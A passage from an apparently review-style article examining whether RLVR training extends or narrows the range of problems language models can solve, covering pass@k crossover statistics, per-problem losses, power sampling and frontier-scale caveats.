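| Leg counting | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 1,024 | 100% / 88% |

ProRL's strongest result is on Boxnet, where it still led the starting model by about 15 points after 16,384 attempts. On graph colouring, the starting model was closing the gap. On dice, the starting model solved nothing in its first few attempts but eventually caught up completely. On leg counting and family relationships, it overtook ProRL after roughly 100 to 250 attempts. Longer training can evidently expand the range of problems a model can solve on some tasks, but in this case it narrowed that range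 on more tasks.

The gains may come from combining skills. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can build new skills by composing old ones, and Wu and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for the tasks on which ProRL kept its lead. A model may be able to do every operation in a puzzle but rarely get all of them right in one answer. Better reliability at each step can then turn near-certain failure into regular success, as it can in programming tasks that require repeated recovery from failed tests.

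The graph-colouring results are similar. With 15 vertices, the starting model succeeded 10% of the time on its first attempt and solved every puzzle within 512 attempts. With 20 vertices, it solved none on its first attempt and 37% within 512. ProRL's first-attempt success fell only from 100% to 88% between the two sizes. Small improvements in reliability would produce this pattern, but so would a better overall method of colouring graphs. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train a model only on short combinations of known operations and test it on much longer ones. If it did better than its improved reliability on each step would predict, it would have learned something about combining operations.

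Whether composition counts as reaching beyond the base model depends on what "already present" means. If it means that the base model can produce the behaviour within a few thousand samples, then composition can clearly reach beyond the base model.

### Which crossings are real, and what causes them

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that scores at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang instead tests whether the RLVR model is reliably ahead of its base model at some smaller k and reliably behind at some larger one. Across nine public RLVR models at common length limits, only one crossing passed this test, and it failed after correcting for multiple tests. For the four models that Yue and colleagues had also used, the curves all visibly crossed between k = 25 and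 k = 74, but three of those crossings could have been noise.

Tight limits on answer length also tend to bias the comparison in favour of RLVR, because unfinished answers count as wrong and the starting model may leave more of them. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-parameter starting model failed to finish 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for its RLVR version, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, where both models nearly always finished, the curves did cross.

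Chen Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 answers to each and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The differences below are the RLVR model's score minus the starting model's, in percentage points.

| RLVR model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Reliable crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
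| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The small models do lose some performance at large k, but these losses are much smaller than the gains at k = 1. There is no sign that they are inevitable. AceReason-7B shows no loss in pass@k on average, at least up to 128 attempts, contrary to the subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price".

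Where losses occur, they come from a small minority of problems. ProRL's starting model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Across the models, most problems that the starting model solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts were solved more often after training, typically two to seven times as often. But 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve were never solved after training, and these account for the entire deficit at large k.

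On the lost problems, the RLVR model nearly always finished its answer and gave the same wrong result each time, often the starting model's most common mistake. It still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. The narrowing therefore extends well beyond the opening of the answer, since the model returns to its mistake even after a long correct start.

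Training can raise accuracy on one problem and lower it on another, even when the model starts out equally accurate on both. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 10% of the time. On the first, a single wrong answer has the other 90% of the probability. On the second, 90 different wrong answers have 1% each. If training sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling, the probability of the right answer falls to about 0.02% on the first problem and rises to 99% on the second.

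*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), which tests one model family on two maths benchmarks, also traces the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. It proposes protecting these problems during training, and most of the method's benefit comes from preserving the model's ability to solve them.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) makes the strongest case that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve. It tracked problems that the base model initially failed to solve and found that some became solvable during training. This evidence alone has a weakness, because the base model might also solve some of them if tested again. A model with a one in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts.

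Their other experiment avoids the problem by comparing pass@256 on whole benchmarks. They restricted training updates to problems with a particular success rate in eight attempts. Updates from problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates from easier problems could lower it, and the drop was larger for easier problems. Much of the usual loss may therefore come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve, which would fit the later training steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that the choice and order of problems can take a model beyond its base.

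The dispute is now over which training extends a model's reach, and on which problems, rather than whether RLVR does so. The original claim that RLVR models stay within their base models' limits is too strong as a generalisation, but it still fairly describes many ordinary training runs. In Chen Yang's controlled experiment, four GRPO versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell behind their base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while an SFT version stayed ahead throughout.

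### Getting the answers without training

If RLVR mostly sharpens a base model's distribution, better sampling might produce similar answers without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a sampler that targets the power distribution, which is formed by raising the probability of every complete answer to a power above one and rescaling the results.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely continuations, and after B only one. The single answer that starts with B has a probability of 40%, while each A answer has 6%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of starting with A to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalising raises the B answer to 82%. The power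 distribution can therefore favour a less likely opening if it leads to a highly probable answer.

Sampling exactly from this distribution would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes changes to a sample and accepts or rejects them according to their relative probability. They report that single answers sampled this way from the base model were about as accurate as those of a model trained with a leading RL method, and sometimes more accurate. The method uses no reward or answer checker. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends it by using entropy to guide the sampling.

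This is better evidence for the selection view than a high pass@k, because the base model's own probabilities are enough to identify the correct answer, and nobody has to pick it out of hundreds. Power sampling needs extra computation for every answer, whereas RLVR needs it only once, during training. Equal average accuracy doesn't mean that the two methods solve the same problems. Power sampling should fail wherever a wrong answer is the most probable one, as in the example of the tempting mistake, whereas training with a reward can in principle correct it.

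In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues looked inside the models for the difference between base and reasoning models. They identified the kinds of step that reasoning models take by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into simpler recurring patterns. They then tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. The base model wrote the text, and signals derived from the reasoning model determined which kind of step came next. To produce that step, they steered the base model along directions in its own hidden states.

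This reconstruction recovered roughly 76% of the performance in models trained by reinforcement learning, but the result was very different for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that models learn fundamentally different things from the two kinds of training. The finding fits the pass@k results, in which distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve more readily than RLVR does. Timing still matters, because a model that can check its work but never does so at the right moment will fail on long problems, and the reconstruction had to take its timing from the trained model.

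### How far this carries to frontier systems

The most detailed comparisons cover open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and it's unclear whether the losses persist in larger ones. In Wu and colleagues' data, AceReason's losses fall from 56 questions at 7 billion parameters to 23 at 14 billion, although the tests weren't identical. Chen Yang found reliable crossings at 1.5 billion parameters and none at 7 billion. A larger model may have fewer tempting mistakes for training to reinforce. But the models and their training recipes also differ, so size isn't the only possible cause.

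Strong starting models also leave little room to observe a gain. The starting models of both 7-billion-parameter systems solved all 30 problems of the 2025 AIME within 8,192 attempts, so RLVR could not have increased the number solved. This result provides very little evidence about problems the starting model would never solve, which matter most at the frontier. Many of these starting models had also learned from DeepSeek's R1, so comparing them with their RLVR versions measures the effect of one more round of training, not the full change from a base model to a reasoning system.

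The part of the argument about base models seems to hold at larger sizes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes evaluating large base models, including a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, using pass@k with many samples. These models could solve difficult tasks without worked examples, even when few attempts succeeded. The tests don't compare the base models with RLVR-trained versions.

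Frontier systems also use tools, which changes what a single attempt can achieve. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to pass@(k, T), where T is the depth of interaction allowed per attempt. On one group of questions, the base model's pass@64 was 6% with no interaction and 84% at T = 1, so access to a tool helped far more than extra attempts. Reinforcement learning extended what the agent could solve, but only to a small set of problems at the edge of its abilities, and the gain appeared only at large k.

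Outside researchers can't settle the question for closed systems because they would need the base model as well as the final one. A developer could test both models on new problems that the base model rarely or never solves, giving them the same tools and many attempts at each problem. Until someone publishes such a test, the small-model results are a good reason to check what a base model can already do before crediting reinforcement learning with a new ability, but they aren't evidence of a limit on what larger training runs can add.
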